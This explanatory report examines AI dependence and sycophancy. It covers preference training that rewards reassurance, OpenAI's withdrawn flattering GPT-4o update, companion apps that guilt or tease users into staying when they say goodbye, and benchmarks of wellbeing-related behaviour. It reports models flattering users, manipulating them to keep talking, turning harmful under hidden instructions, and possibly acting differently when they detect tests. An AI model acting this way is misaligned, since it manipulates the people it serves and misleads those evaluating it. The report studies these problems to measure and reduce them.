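1. The person has lost something specific, such as a skill, time with friends or the ability to get through an evening, that they would have kept without the system.
2. They want to keep it, or would if they knew they were losing it.
3. The loss is greater than the benefit they get from the system.

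Eyeglasses don't meet the first condition, and a tourist's navigation app doesn't meet the second. For children, the second condition should depend on what they are likely to want as adults, since many 15-year-olds would happily give up algebra.

Even when the loss is real, the third condition can change whether the reliance counts as harmful. Suppose an assistant saves a programmer four hours a week, but a day without it now takes two hours longer than it used to. The assistant would have to be unavailable on more than two days a week before the programmer lost time overall. This calculation leaves out mistakes in the AI's code that the programmer no longer notices. Shen and Tamkin found the largest loss in the ability to spot such mistakes, which may harm other people if the code runs a hospital's records.

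The programmer could occasionally do a task without AI and compare it with earlier work to see whether the skill is fading. The person who feels they must talk to a chatbot when anxious could alternate weeks with and without it, if that is safe, and note how long each bad spell lasts. If the anxiety is worst in the first week without the chatbot and then eases, that would suggest a habit the person can unlearn. If the spells are longer in every week without it, the chatbot may be helping, much as glasses do, unless those spells are also longer than the ones the person had before starting to use it.

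The widower who talks to a companion chatbot every evening is harder to judge. His contact with friends may have fallen because of the chatbot, or because his friends are getting old. A voluntary break of a few weeks could help him find out which. If he still sees nobody and misses the conversations, the chatbot has probably displaced very little. If he starts going to the bridge club and is glad of it, the chatbot had been displacing time with other people, as his daughter thought.

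Grief after an update is the easiest of these cases to study, because companies often release new versions to some users before others. If a company chose the early users at random and asked both them and the remaining users about their mood, sleep and time with friends, it would learn how much distress the update caused and how long the distress lasted. It could also halt the release if the early users were coping badly.

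## Do training and business incentives reward holding people's attention?

A company that ran such a test might learn that an update hurts people and release it anyway, because the update also keeps them talking. The four views disagree about how likely this is. Advocates of early action tend to treat flattery and dependence as faults that developers will fix once they can measure them. Defenders of user control, and many advocates of withdrawal, suspect that systems hold people's attention because companies profit from it.

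The harm could arise by design or as a side effect of training. Someone at a company could decide to hold users' attention, for example by writing a clingy goodbye or training a model to lengthen conversations. It could also happen without such a decision, if a developer trains a model to give replies that people like and those replies also bring people back.

### How training on single replies favours reassurance

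Suppose a woman asks an assistant every evening whether her new boyfriend's short messages mean he is losing interest. The assistant could say he is probably busy and she shouldn't worry. Or it could say that nobody can tell from a few messages and ask what stops her from raising it with him.

Developers commonly train assistants on people's preferences between replies like these. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps:

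1. Raters compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. Suppose 60% choose the comforting reply.
2. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives the comforting reply a higher score.
3. The developer adjusts the assistant to produce high-scoring replies more often.

The third step can turn a mild preference into a fixed habit. In the standard mathematical version, if the reward model fits the raters' choices exactly:

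new odds of comforting = old odds × (raters' odds)^(1/β)

The constant β sets how strongly training holds the assistant to its earlier behaviour. Raters preferred the comforting reply by 60 to 40, which is odds of 1.5. If the assistant used to give each reply half the time, a β of 0.5 raises the share of comforting replies to 69%. A β of 0.1 raises it to 98%, so the woman would almost never get the question, even though four in ten raters preferred it.

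This process doesn't account for the next evening. Anderson and colleagues use a similar example and note that one comforting answer isn't wrong, since the boyfriend may really be busy. The harm comes from repeating it, which can delay an honest look at the relationship for weeks.

A developer could instead ask the woman after six weeks whether she regrets how she handled things. By then she has had 42 conversations. If each contained ten replies, her one answer has to rate all 420, and it also depends on her friends, her job and the boyfriend. Researchers call the difficulty of tracing an outcome like this to particular replies the credit-assignment problem.

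Delayed outcomes are also slow and expensive to collect. About 200 comparisons are enough to detect a 60–40 preference, and a few raters could produce them in a day. Detecting a small difference in wellbeing takes thousands of people, as in the trial proposed earlier, plus the six-week wait, so a developer who needs a training signal within a month will use the comparisons.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, because the fault lies in asking people which reply is better. More of the same comparisons would only measure the 60% more precisely. But raters who saw all six weeks of conversations might choose differently, so the claim applies to comparisons of single replies, not to preferences in general.

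*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a way to correct sycophancy during training. The developer looks for the model closest to the fully trained one that doesn't agree with users more often than the model did before preference training. The paper also describes earlier evidence on the cause of sycophancy as mostly observational. Researchers often couldn't tell whether the reward model, the training method or both made models more agreeable.

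### What people approve of

There is better evidence that people like agreement. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 language models with people who answer requests for advice, and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. In one exchange that The Decoder describes, someone asked whether it was all right to hang rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

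The models also sided with the writer in 51% of posts where a Reddit community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. However, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explained in the preprint that the models had to give one of two verdicts, so random guessing would have produced a figure of about 50%.

In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unacceptable. People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted it more and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it for similar questions. An intention stated after one conversation is evidence of future reliance, but not of dependence.

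The experiments had no neutral version, so some of the gap may come from harsh criticism making people doubt themselves. The researchers also chose ambiguous conflicts for the live conversations, so some people who felt less need to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. In a separate experiment with imagined conflicts, a warmer or more machine-like tone made no significant difference to people's judgements. An honest assistant therefore doesn't have to sound cold, and developers can't fix sycophancy by making an assistant sound less friendly.

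Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar problems in ordinary use. They had AI models classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They were looking for "disempowerment", in which a conversation leads someone to believe false things, make value judgements that aren't their own, or act against their values. A single conversation rarely shows what the user did next, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.

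Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 cases. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

Some users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic interest and got exact wording, emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before sending. A few came back to say they regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

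Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share fell below average when users showed signs, often including regret, of having acted against their values. But it stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Training a model on such ratings would therefore reward some of the harm that users don't notice, while penalising the harm they do.

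This evidence is also limited because people choose whether to rate a conversation, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. The woman who asks about her boyfriend might have liked the harder question just as much if she had seen it.

One test in the same study counts against the simplest account, in which preference training steadily makes a model worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts that invited disempowering answers, and a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies picked the best. This selection didn't change the share of disempowering replies much. The preference model therefore gave little protection against them, though it also didn't push towards harm as raw user ratings might.

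### The update that OpenAI withdrew

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, released in April 2025, that validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

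OpenAI's tests before the launch of its GPT-4o update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests that could affect the launch measured sycophancy. The company went ahead because of the users' response. It finished releasing the update on a Friday and began withdrawing it the following Monday. In its first statement, quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

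OpenAI's update changed several things at once, including how the model handled memory, and the company called its explanation an early assessment. The episode is still the clearest public case of a company strengthening an approval signal and getting a more sycophantic model. It also contradicts the strong form of the argument in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, because by OpenAI's account another part of the reward had kept sycophancy under control.

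OpenAI released the model because it scored well on the company's own measures, despite its testers' concerns. The episode looks like an accident, since OpenAI withdrew the model even with those scores, but the model was so effusive that people noticed within days. A model only slightly more agreeable than usual could have passed the same tests and stayed in use.

### Goodbyes that keep people talking

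There is a stronger case that companion apps hold people's attention by design, because many earn more when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had GPT-4o play the user in 1,200 short conversations across six apps. GPT-4o said goodbye after four exchanges, and two researchers judged whether the app's reply used an emotional tactic to keep the user from leaving.

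PolyBuzz did so in 59% of conversations, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. The average for these five was 37%. Flourish, the wellbeing app described earlier, never did. In three sets of real conversations, between 11% and 23% included a goodbye, though longer conversations were more likely to include one.

The researchers then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 people who had chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and could leave whenever they wanted after saying goodbye. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of the same replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it.

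| Reply to the goodbye | Average time people stayed | Intention to quit the app, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 46 |
| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Demands an answer before the user goes | 55 seconds | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 42 seconds | 70 |

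The promise of one more thing kept people in the conversation by making them curious, and the other tactics worked partly by making them angry enough to reply. Enjoyment didn't explain why they stayed. In a sample of people who sent at least one more message, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave. Many did so politely, and one offered to come back after eight o'clock.

The last column partly supports the idea that customers will punish such behaviour, since people said they would abandon an app that grabbed or begged. But the reply that kept them longest did not make them any more likely to quit, so a company that tested all five for retention would probably keep that one. De Freitas and colleagues describe the effect as a rise in engagement of up to 14 times, though the extra time comes to less than a minute and a half.

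The audit shows what the apps do but not why. De Freitas and colleagues treat the tactics as default behaviour because they appeared after only four exchanges, which seems right. But default behaviour can come from a written instruction, from training that rewards longer conversations, or from training on fiction in which lovers beg each other to stay. Users also create many of the characters on apps such as Character.ai.

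Revenue alone explains little of the difference between the apps. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carry advertising, yet PolyBuzz and Talkie had the highest rates of the five and Chai had the lowest. Flourish is a public benefit corporation and had no paid extras at the time. This fits the idea that incentives matter, but Flourish is only one app and differs from the rest in purpose and audience.

The incentive also differs between products. Anderson and colleagues argue that usage-based pricing and retention targets reward continued interaction. A flat monthly fee complicates this, because the company pays for the computing power that each extra message uses. Such a company wants subscribers to renew more than it wants them to talk for another hour. It still has a reason to please them in each conversation, but little reason to find out how they are doing six weeks later.

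### The case for giving people what they prefer

There are good reasons to train on users' preferences. A rating is at least evidence from the person the assistant serves, and a developer who sets it aside has to substitute someone else's idea of a good life. Ratings also catch ordinary failures. OpenAI reports that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Anderson and colleagues accept immediate preferences as a reasonable goal for coding, summaries and searches.

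The woman is an adult who asked for reassurance. Most people in the study of Claude conversations also asked for the verdicts and scripts they got. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others. People also leave decisions to doctors, older sisters and horoscopes, and few people would expect an older sister to change how she gives advice because of it.

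Systems that hold back can also fail people. ChatGPT users complained that the model was too flattering, then that its successor seemed cold. Heavy-handed guidance makes people push back or leave. A man whose mother died this morning does not need an assistant to question how he sees things. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, colder versions of a chatbot did not improve people's emotional health.

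This defence works better against a developer who wants to overrule users than against one who wants to ask them again later. If the woman says in six weeks that she wishes someone had been blunter, that is her preference too, and she formed it with more information. Training on single replies counts only her preference when she reads the reply.

### An opt-in mode for long-term wellbeing

Anderson and colleagues propose that every provider offer at least one widely available mode that it trains and evaluates for long-term wellbeing. Users would opt in and pick a role for the assistant. A concierge would do what they ask, a collaborator would think a problem through with them, and a coach would challenge them when it matters. When the assistant pushed back, it would give a short reason tied to the user's own goals, and the user could overrule it or switch roles.

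With the coach on, the assistant might point out on the tenth evening that the woman has asked the same question every night, and offer to help her work out what to say to her boyfriend. She could reply that she only wants comfort that night, and get it.

The training could use three kinds of signal, which differ in cost:

- **Signs in a single reply:** These include whether the reply helps someone live with uncertainty, invites them to see another person's side, and keeps comfort separate from endorsement. They are cheap to score, but researchers would have to check that they predict anything that matters.
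- **Forecasts:** A model learns to predict how a conversation will turn out from its first part, and the developer uses the prediction as a reward along the way. Someone still has to define a good outcome first.
- **Whole histories:** Training favours series of conversations that end in less regret. This comes closest to the real goal and costs the most, because people have to report outcomes over weeks or months.

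They answer four objections:

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| Preference training is the best default, and a wellbeing goal would make assistants intrusive or moralizing | Keep the default and add one mode beside it |
| Long-term outcomes are too noisy and too private to measure | Collect a minimum of data from volunteers; companies already train on engagement without checking its long-run effects |
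| Training for wellbeing imposes someone's values | Users choose the role, see the reasons and can overrule the assistant |
| Changing the product is enough, so training can stay as it is | A model trained for approval will keep working against the product's safeguards |

The reply on paternalism is convincing for people who choose the coaching mode, but less so for people who don't. Someone who craves reassurance at eleven at night is unlikely to switch the mode on. A provider could offer the choice at a calmer time, as with the bedtime rule discussed earlier. Anderson and colleagues also admit that defaults and labels can steer people even when the mode is optional.

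The privacy problem is harder than their reply suggests. Besides asking follow-up questions, they want the mode to look for repeated reassurance-seeking, growing distress and lost sleep across a conversation, which means closely monitoring the subjects people most want to keep private. The volunteers who answer a questionnaire six weeks later may also differ from people who have stopped using the app, so a model trained on their answers could learn what suits satisfied users.

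OpenAI's experience gives some support to the fourth objection. It first changed the instructions that GPT-4o receives with every conversation, and it reports that this quickly removed much of the harm, although it still went on to restore the older version of the model. Better instructions may be a reasonable first step while nobody has the long-term data that the retraining would need.

### Scoring replies for dependence

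Manir and Oates (2026), in *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents*, tried the cheapest of those three signals. Their system drafts several replies, scores each one and sends the best. The score, or utility, is:

U = 1.00 × autonomy − 1.00 × dependency − 1.25 × coercion + 0.35 × supportiveness

Four small language models rate each reply from 1 to 5 on these qualities. Manir and Oates set the weights by hand, with the largest for coercion. With invented ratings, the two replies to the woman might compare like this:

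| Reply | Autonomy | Dependency | Coercion | Supportiveness | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "He's probably just busy" | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | −1.5 |
| "What stops you from asking him?" | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2.15 |

The second reply scores much higher because a point of supportiveness counts only about a third as much as a point of autonomy, whereas preference training in the earlier example selected the first reply.

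The "care" in the name is a number between 0 and 1 that estimates how vulnerable the user is, based on a written profile of their goals, boundaries and stresses. A higher number makes one of the five draft replies more cautious by reducing the randomness in its wording, but does not affect the other four.

Manir and Oates built a benchmark of 2,000 synthetic dialogues from templates and split it between training and testing. The dialogues cover six situations: dependence on reassurance, overprotection, manipulative care, pressure through fear or guilt, support for independent decisions, and memory for boundaries the user has set. On 200 test dialogues, average utility was 0.16 with ordinary fine-tuning, 0.34 with preference training on pairs of replies ranked by utility, and 0.41 with the full system.

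The gain is small relative to the possible utility range of −9.9 to 4.5. About four-fifths of the gain came from lower coercion scores. The average dependency score fell only from 2.33 to 2.30, although the stated aim was "support without dependency".

The care signal's contribution is also unclear. Used alone, it lowered utility to −0.15. Choosing among the other four drafts gave 0.03, which is odd because the highest scorer should never have done worse than the ordinary model's reply if that reply was one of the four.

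Other limits make the result a proof of concept at most. The language model has 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than everyday assistants have. The same automated scorers chose the replies and graded them, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. One human rater compared 24 pairs of replies and preferred the full system in 14, but random choices would produce a result at least that high about 27% of the time. Manir and Oates ran only the ordinary version on real conversations, and they used only ten.

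Even a much larger test of this kind would not answer the main question, because each scorer sees a single reply and the dependency rating is a guess about what will happen to the user later. Checking whether those guesses are accurate would require following real people for weeks.

### How to tell an accident from an incentive

A developer could test the training explanation by training three versions of one model: one on raters' choices between single replies, one on those choices plus users' thumbs-up ratings, and one on those choices plus people's judgements several weeks later. It would then randomly assign volunteers to use one version for three months and record how often each version agreed with users who were wrong, how long people talked to it, and how they were doing at the end.

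If single-reply preferences cause the problem, the third version should flatter less and leave people with fewer regrets than the other two. If all three flatter equally, the cause probably lies earlier, perhaps in the human writing that models first learn from. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* notes that earlier evidence does not separate the effect of the reward from that of the training method. Training each version at several strengths would also help to separate them.

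To learn what a company intended, outsiders would need its records of past tests, because experiments on users can't show intent. The most useful records would cover cases in which one version kept people longer and another left them better off. If the company usually released the version that kept people longer, it could not easily attribute that pattern to its training method.

Companion apps are easier to check. An auditor with access could run the same model without the company's instructions and say goodbye to it 200 times. If the pleading stops, it came from those instructions. If it continues, it comes from the training or from the characters that users create. Outsiders can also repeat the original audit without anyone's permission. De Freitas and colleagues published their figures in 2025, so if more than half of an app's goodbyes still involve begging or teasing, the company knows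 about it.

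## How evaluators can measure benefit and cost together

Auditing how a companion app responds when users say goodbye can show that it pressures them to stay, but not whether it helps them. An app could pressure users and still ease their loneliness, or do neither, so anyone comparing two systems needs evidence of both pressure and benefit.

### How a single score misleads

Companies often judge a product by engagement, such as minutes of use per day. A man who can no longer get through an evening without his companion app raises that figure, so his dependence counts as success. Time in state doesn't reward heavy use, but it can hide a loss of capacity, as in the example near the start. Low usage is also ambiguous because it can mean either recovery or neglect.

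*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) criticises rankings based on users' votes because the samples are unrepresentative and the rankings can be gamed. A more representative sample would help, but people also give high ratings to flattery that does them no good.

### Four quantities to report side by side

| Quantity | How to measure it | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Change in time in state | Ask people at random moments how they feel, and compare them with a group that has no system | Count only the people who kept using the system |
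| Burden | Count prompts, false alarms and opt-outs | Pack several requests into one long prompt, or hide the off switch |
| Pressure | Have testers decline help, say goodbye and override settings, then record what the system does | Accept the refusal politely and send a guilt-inducing notification the next morning |
| Performance after planned withdrawal | Remove the system on an agreed date and time how long people take to recover alone | Choose an easy week, or test only a skill that the system has drilled |

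Users' own reports are a safer measure of time in state than the system's estimates, though the estimates take no extra work to collect. Quan and colleagues compared their chatbot's estimates with users' reports and found a closer match for how pleasant and in control people felt than for how agitated they were, which matters a good deal in stress.

Questions asked at random times rarely catch a rare state, though. The 300 minutes of weekly distress in the earlier example are about 4.5% of waking time, so five questions a day would catch fewer than two distressed moments a week. That is enough data to compare groups over a month, but not to learn much about one person.

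Evaluators should interpret measures of burden and pressure together, because few people will opt out of a system that is hard to switch off, even if they find it burdensome. They also need to ask people about a random sample of the prompts they received, because an ignored prompt may have been a false alarm, or the person may have needed help and missed it.

### Two systems and two rankings

These invented trial results compare two systems that are equally easy to refuse. Each score is the percentage reduction in time in state, minus 0.2 points for each weekly prompt and a penalty for each percentage point by which unaided recovery has slowed.

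| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in time in state | 30% | 18% |
| Prompts per week | 35 | 10 |
| Slowing of unaided recovery | 20% | None |
| Score if slowing costs 0.2 a point | 30 − 7 − 4 = 19 | 18 − 2 = 16 |
| Score if slowing costs 0.5 a point | 30 − 7 − 10 = 13 | 18 − 2 = 16 |

The ranking changes when the penalty for slowing exceeds 0.35. Trial results can't show whether 0.35 is too high or too low, because the penalty reflects how much someone values being able to cope alone. Advocates of early action would probably set it lower than advocates of withdrawal would. The penalty for prompts can also change the ranking. With the slowing penalty at 0.2, B takes the lead once the penalty for each prompt exceeds 0.32 points.

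Part of the disagreement may be about how often the system is unavailable, which is a factual question. Suppose an evaluator objects to slower recovery only because it adds distress when the system is unavailable. After the deduction for prompts, A scores 23 points while it is running and −20 while it isn't, and B scores 16 and 0. A is better if people have to manage without it less than about 26% of the time. An evaluator who values self-reliance for its own sake would still want a larger deduction for slower recovery.

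Pressure is better handled as a minimum standard than as another penalty, because a penalty would let a system offset guilt trips with enough relief. Evaluators should publish the four results and the penalties they chose, so that readers can substitute their own penalties.

### Benchmarks that score single replies

The main benchmarks for conversational systems measure only part of the benefit and cost. They score what a model writes, which helps evaluators detect pressure and behaviour that might encourage dependence. They don't measure how long people spend in distress or how well they cope after the system is withdrawn. ProactiveBench, discussed earlier, covers unrequested offers but scores whether people would accept them.

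HumaneBench, from the public benefit corporation Building Humane Technology, tests whether models protect users' wellbeing. Rumage (2025), in Built In, describes its 800 scenarios, which are based on eight principles. *A new AI benchmark tests whether chatbots protect human wellbeing* (Bellan, 2025) reports that three AI models judged the replies, alongside some manual scoring.

The news site ForkLog reports that all 15 models behaved acceptably under normal conditions, but 67% turned harmful when told to ignore human interests. GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 still behaved acceptably when told this. The second test is relevant to companion apps because their makers write hidden instructions for the models and could tell them to put engagement first.

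*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) looked more closely at companionship. Language models wrote 368 test messages based on 53 Reddit posts about bonds with chatbots. In one example, a user tells the assistant that it alone understands them. Another model, Qwen-3, rated each reply for behaviour that deepens a bond, such as expressing human-like emotion, and behaviour that sets boundaries, such as directing the user to other people.

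All four models tested deepened bonds more than they set boundaries. Gemma-3 did this the most and Phi-4 the least. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to resist a human role when users spoke of love or friendship. When users revealed problems such as loneliness or grief, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma-3 were the least likely to set boundaries.

These ratings are less reliable when they come from only one judge. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026), a study of personal disclosure to chatbots, applied the same measures with three AI judges and used the majority rating. All three gave different ratings in only about 1.6% of cases. This suggests the judges were consistent, but AI judges can agree and still differ from people.

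*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested six behaviours that support people's control over their own lives, with 500 simulated requests for each. In one set, a user asks the model to make an important life decision and says they will act on the answer. OpenAI's o3 scored each reply, starting from ten points and deducting some for each fault on a list.

Across 25 models, average scores ranged from 24% for asking clarifying questions to 42% for respecting a user's unusual values. Anthropic's models averaged 60% for leaving important decisions to the user and xAI's averaged 18%, but Anthropic's had the lowest average for respecting unusual values.

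One of the six behaviours Sturgeon and colleagues measure is declining to become a user's partner, friend or professional adviser. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 94% on it, and the later Claude Sonnet 4 scored 13%. Whether the lower score is worse depends on one's view of companionship. The higher-scoring model would serve a widower who has chosen a chatbot's company less well. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that some people would welcome such a relationship, and they advise developers not to treat the scores as targets.

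They checked the judge more thoroughly than most. They had 468 crowdworkers assess 900 replies, with about five people assessing each reply. On an agreement scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the judge, o3, scored 0.58 against the workers' average, while individual workers scored 0.32 against the average of the others. The judge therefore did better than a typical worker, but that is a modest standard because people disagree so much about autonomy.

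### Longer conversations

All three benchmarks test one reply at a time. *The measurement problem we can't ignore*, an essay by a developer of HumaneBench, accepts that answering questions about dependence requires methods that track patterns over time.

Newer tests use longer conversations. In mPACT, trained psychologists talk to the chatbot at length, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). Leading AI labs pay mPACT's maker, Mpathic, for advice, so the company has a commercial interest in the subject.

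*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) adapted 26 benchmarks, including HumaneBench and HumanAgencyBench, into 809 yes-or-no criteria. Claude Sonnet 5 simulated teenage and adult users in conversations of up to six exchanges and tried to make the tested model fail. GPT-5.6 Luna then judged whether a particular behaviour had appeared.

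In one conversation, the simulated user felt unheard by their sister. Gemini 3.7 Flash at first distinguished its replies from human understanding, but when the user kept pushing the comparison, it called itself a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation". A test that stopped at the first reply would have missed this later claim.

The results for ten models, over 48,540 conversations, were:

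| Model | Helpful behaviour shown | Harmful behaviour avoided | Psychological harms avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 75% | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75% | 66% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73% | 64% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 72% | 60% | 52% |
| Grok 4.6 | 71% | 64% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 50% | 41% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 68% | 51% | 42% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63% | 39% | 32% |
| GLM-5.2 | 63% | 40% | 31% |
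| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59% | 30% | 24% |

The models differed much more in avoiding harm than in being helpful. They did worst on learning, where they avoided harmful behaviour, such as doing a student's work, in 16% of conversations. For a set of harmful behaviours linked to emotional dependence, the average avoidance rate was 35%, and Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest rate at 60%.

These figures don't estimate how often models misbehave in ordinary use, because the simulated users often put heavy pressure on the models. The project's own reviewers found significant or extreme pressure in 71% of a sample of conversations. Some criteria may also be faulty. In one set of tests about intruding on people's planning, all ten models failed every test of avoiding harm, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want to check those criteria before blaming the models.

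The rankings depend on how the results are weighted, as they did for systems A and B. GPT-5.6 Luna drops from second to fourth at avoiding harm if each benchmark, rather than each conversation, counts equally.

Nineteen outside experts checked some of the judge's verdicts, and the judge agreed with the majority of experts in 83% of cases. That figure appears to cover only 36 conversations, because few had several reviewers. Pairs of experts agreed with each other 44% to 73% of the time, depending on the criterion. When the judge assessed 240 conversations three times each, it gave the same verdict every time for 82.5% of them.

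GPT-5.6 Luna was both the judge and one of the models tested, and it and GPT-5.6 Terra took the top two places. That ranking may be accurate, but it would be easy to check by repeating the judging with another company's model.

### What simulated users leave out

Tests with simulated users can't measure whether an assistant leads people to neglect their friends or lose skills. ImpactBench detected Claude Sonnet 5 writing a whole essay for a simulated student, but it could not measure what a real student would have failed to learn. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues likewise say that their tests of autonomy don't show that users become more autonomous. Researchers at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab add that there are still no widely trusted simulators of people.

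Some faults appear only when a person returns to a system. Users found that the chatbot Quan and colleagues built could lose earlier corrections and repeat advice. A six-exchange test would not expose these problems.

Models may also detect that they are being tested. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues took steps to reduce this but could not rule it out. A model that detects a scripted goodbye might let the tester leave but still plead with real users to stay, even if nobody at the company intended this.

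### A trial with a withdrawal phase

The nine-month trial proposed earlier would test whether AI improves people's lives. A shorter one could measure all four quantities for systems A and B:

1. For four weeks, nobody has a system. Participants record how long their bad spells last.
2. For the next 12 weeks, participants use A, B or neither, by random assignment. Researchers log prompts, false alarms and opt-outs, and what happens when people refuse help.
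3. Half the users of each system, chosen at random, then give it up for six weeks. The other half keep it for those six weeks.
4. The remaining users give up their system for six weeks too. Researchers follow everyone until the end, including people who dropped out of using a system.

All participants learn in advance when they will lose access to the assistant. They may prepare for it, so the trial could underestimate the effect of a sudden outage, but removing help from distressed people without warning would be hard to justify.

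The third stage mainly compares people who have just given up a system with people who never had one. If bad spells last 36 minutes in the first group and 30 in the second, the system has made recovery take 20% longer. Neither group now has the system's help, so researchers can use every spell instead of relying on the unusual ones that the system missed. A second comparison, with people who still have the system, shows how much relief the first group gave up. A micro-randomised trial could not measure either effect.

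Researchers should report recovery times for each week of the withdrawal to show whether the gap closes. Six weeks is too short to establish that any remaining gap is permanent.

If people's average recovery times have a standard deviation of 15 minutes, a trial with about 100 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a six-minute difference. Detecting a 5% slowing would take about 16 times as many people, so a small trial can rule out a severe loss of capacity but not a mild one.

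As in the longer trial, anyone in crisis should get human support. In this trial, they should also get their system back if they want it. The analysis should still count them in their original group, because leaving them out would hide the worst effects of withdrawal and make the system look safer than it is.

### The privacy cost of follow-up

These measurements require people to keep describing their worst moments, sometimes after they have stopped using the product. The questions also take attention. Five a day is 35 a week, as many interruptions as system A makes, and people with no system would have to answer them too.

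Asking questions during only one week in four would reduce the total over 12 weeks from 420 per person to 105. If distress fills 4.5% of waking time, a group of 100 people would still report about 470 distressed moments, probably enough to detect a 30% reduction. Phones could store the answers and send researchers weekly totals, although this would make it harder for outsiders to check for errors. Researchers can measure recovery time without the text of the conversations.

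Skipping follow-up also has a downside. Scibetta, Pellegrino and colleagues (2025) reviewed 27 papers on AI wellbeing tools in *Intelligent support for digital wellbeing*. They warn about privacy risks and over-reliance, and note that developers release many such tools without proper testing. Users of an untested product may give up data for years without learning whether the product helps them, while a study can collect similar data from a few hundred volunteers who agree to close monitoring for a limited time.

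The developer is a poor choice to hold the follow-up data, because records of when former users feel worst would also show the company when they are easiest to win back. A university or an independent auditor could collect the answers, give the company only group results, and delete the individual records on a date set before the trial begins.

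## Safeguards in products and in law

Developers and lawmakers have introduced safeguards without waiting for trials like that one. Large AI companies send break reminders, test their models for replies that encourage dependence, and point distressed users to human help. Several governments have written rules for the same situations. These safeguards can themselves interrupt people, require monitoring or hurt someone who feels pushed away.

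### Reminders and reliance tests in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) announced a pop-up that appears during long sessions. It tells users that they have been chatting a while and asks, "is this a good time for a break?" The two buttons are "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Declining takes one tap and the wording doesn't use guilt, so the reminder does well on the refusal test described earlier. The announcement doesn't include the session length that triggers the pop-up or any results.

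OpenAI says it cares less about how long people spend in ChatGPT than about whether they got what they came for, but it tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that the product is useful. A dependent user counts as a success on that measure, as on other engagement measures.

A second safeguard works through the model's replies. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes adding emotional reliance to the company's standard safety tests for new models. The safeguard applies when someone shows signs of becoming attached to ChatGPT at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations. In a sample conversation, a user prefers talking to AI over real people. ChatGPT thanks them, says it is there "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them", and asks what makes talking to it easier.

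The published results are good, but they vary with who grades the replies. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the score for emotional reliance rises from 0.507 for the August 2025 version of GPT-5 to 0.976 for the October version, so failures fell by about 95%. Language models graded this test, which OpenAI describes as a check that replies don't break its policies on unhealthy dependence. Clinicians who rated replies to difficult conversations found only 42% fewer undesired answers from the October version than from GPT-4o. The two comparisons used different older models, so the figures needn't match, but the improvement the clinicians found is much less impressive. OpenAI estimates that failures in real traffic fell by about 80%.

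None of these figures shows whether users became less dependent. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71 to 77% of the time across the mental health topics they rated, so which reply is desirable is partly a matter of opinion.

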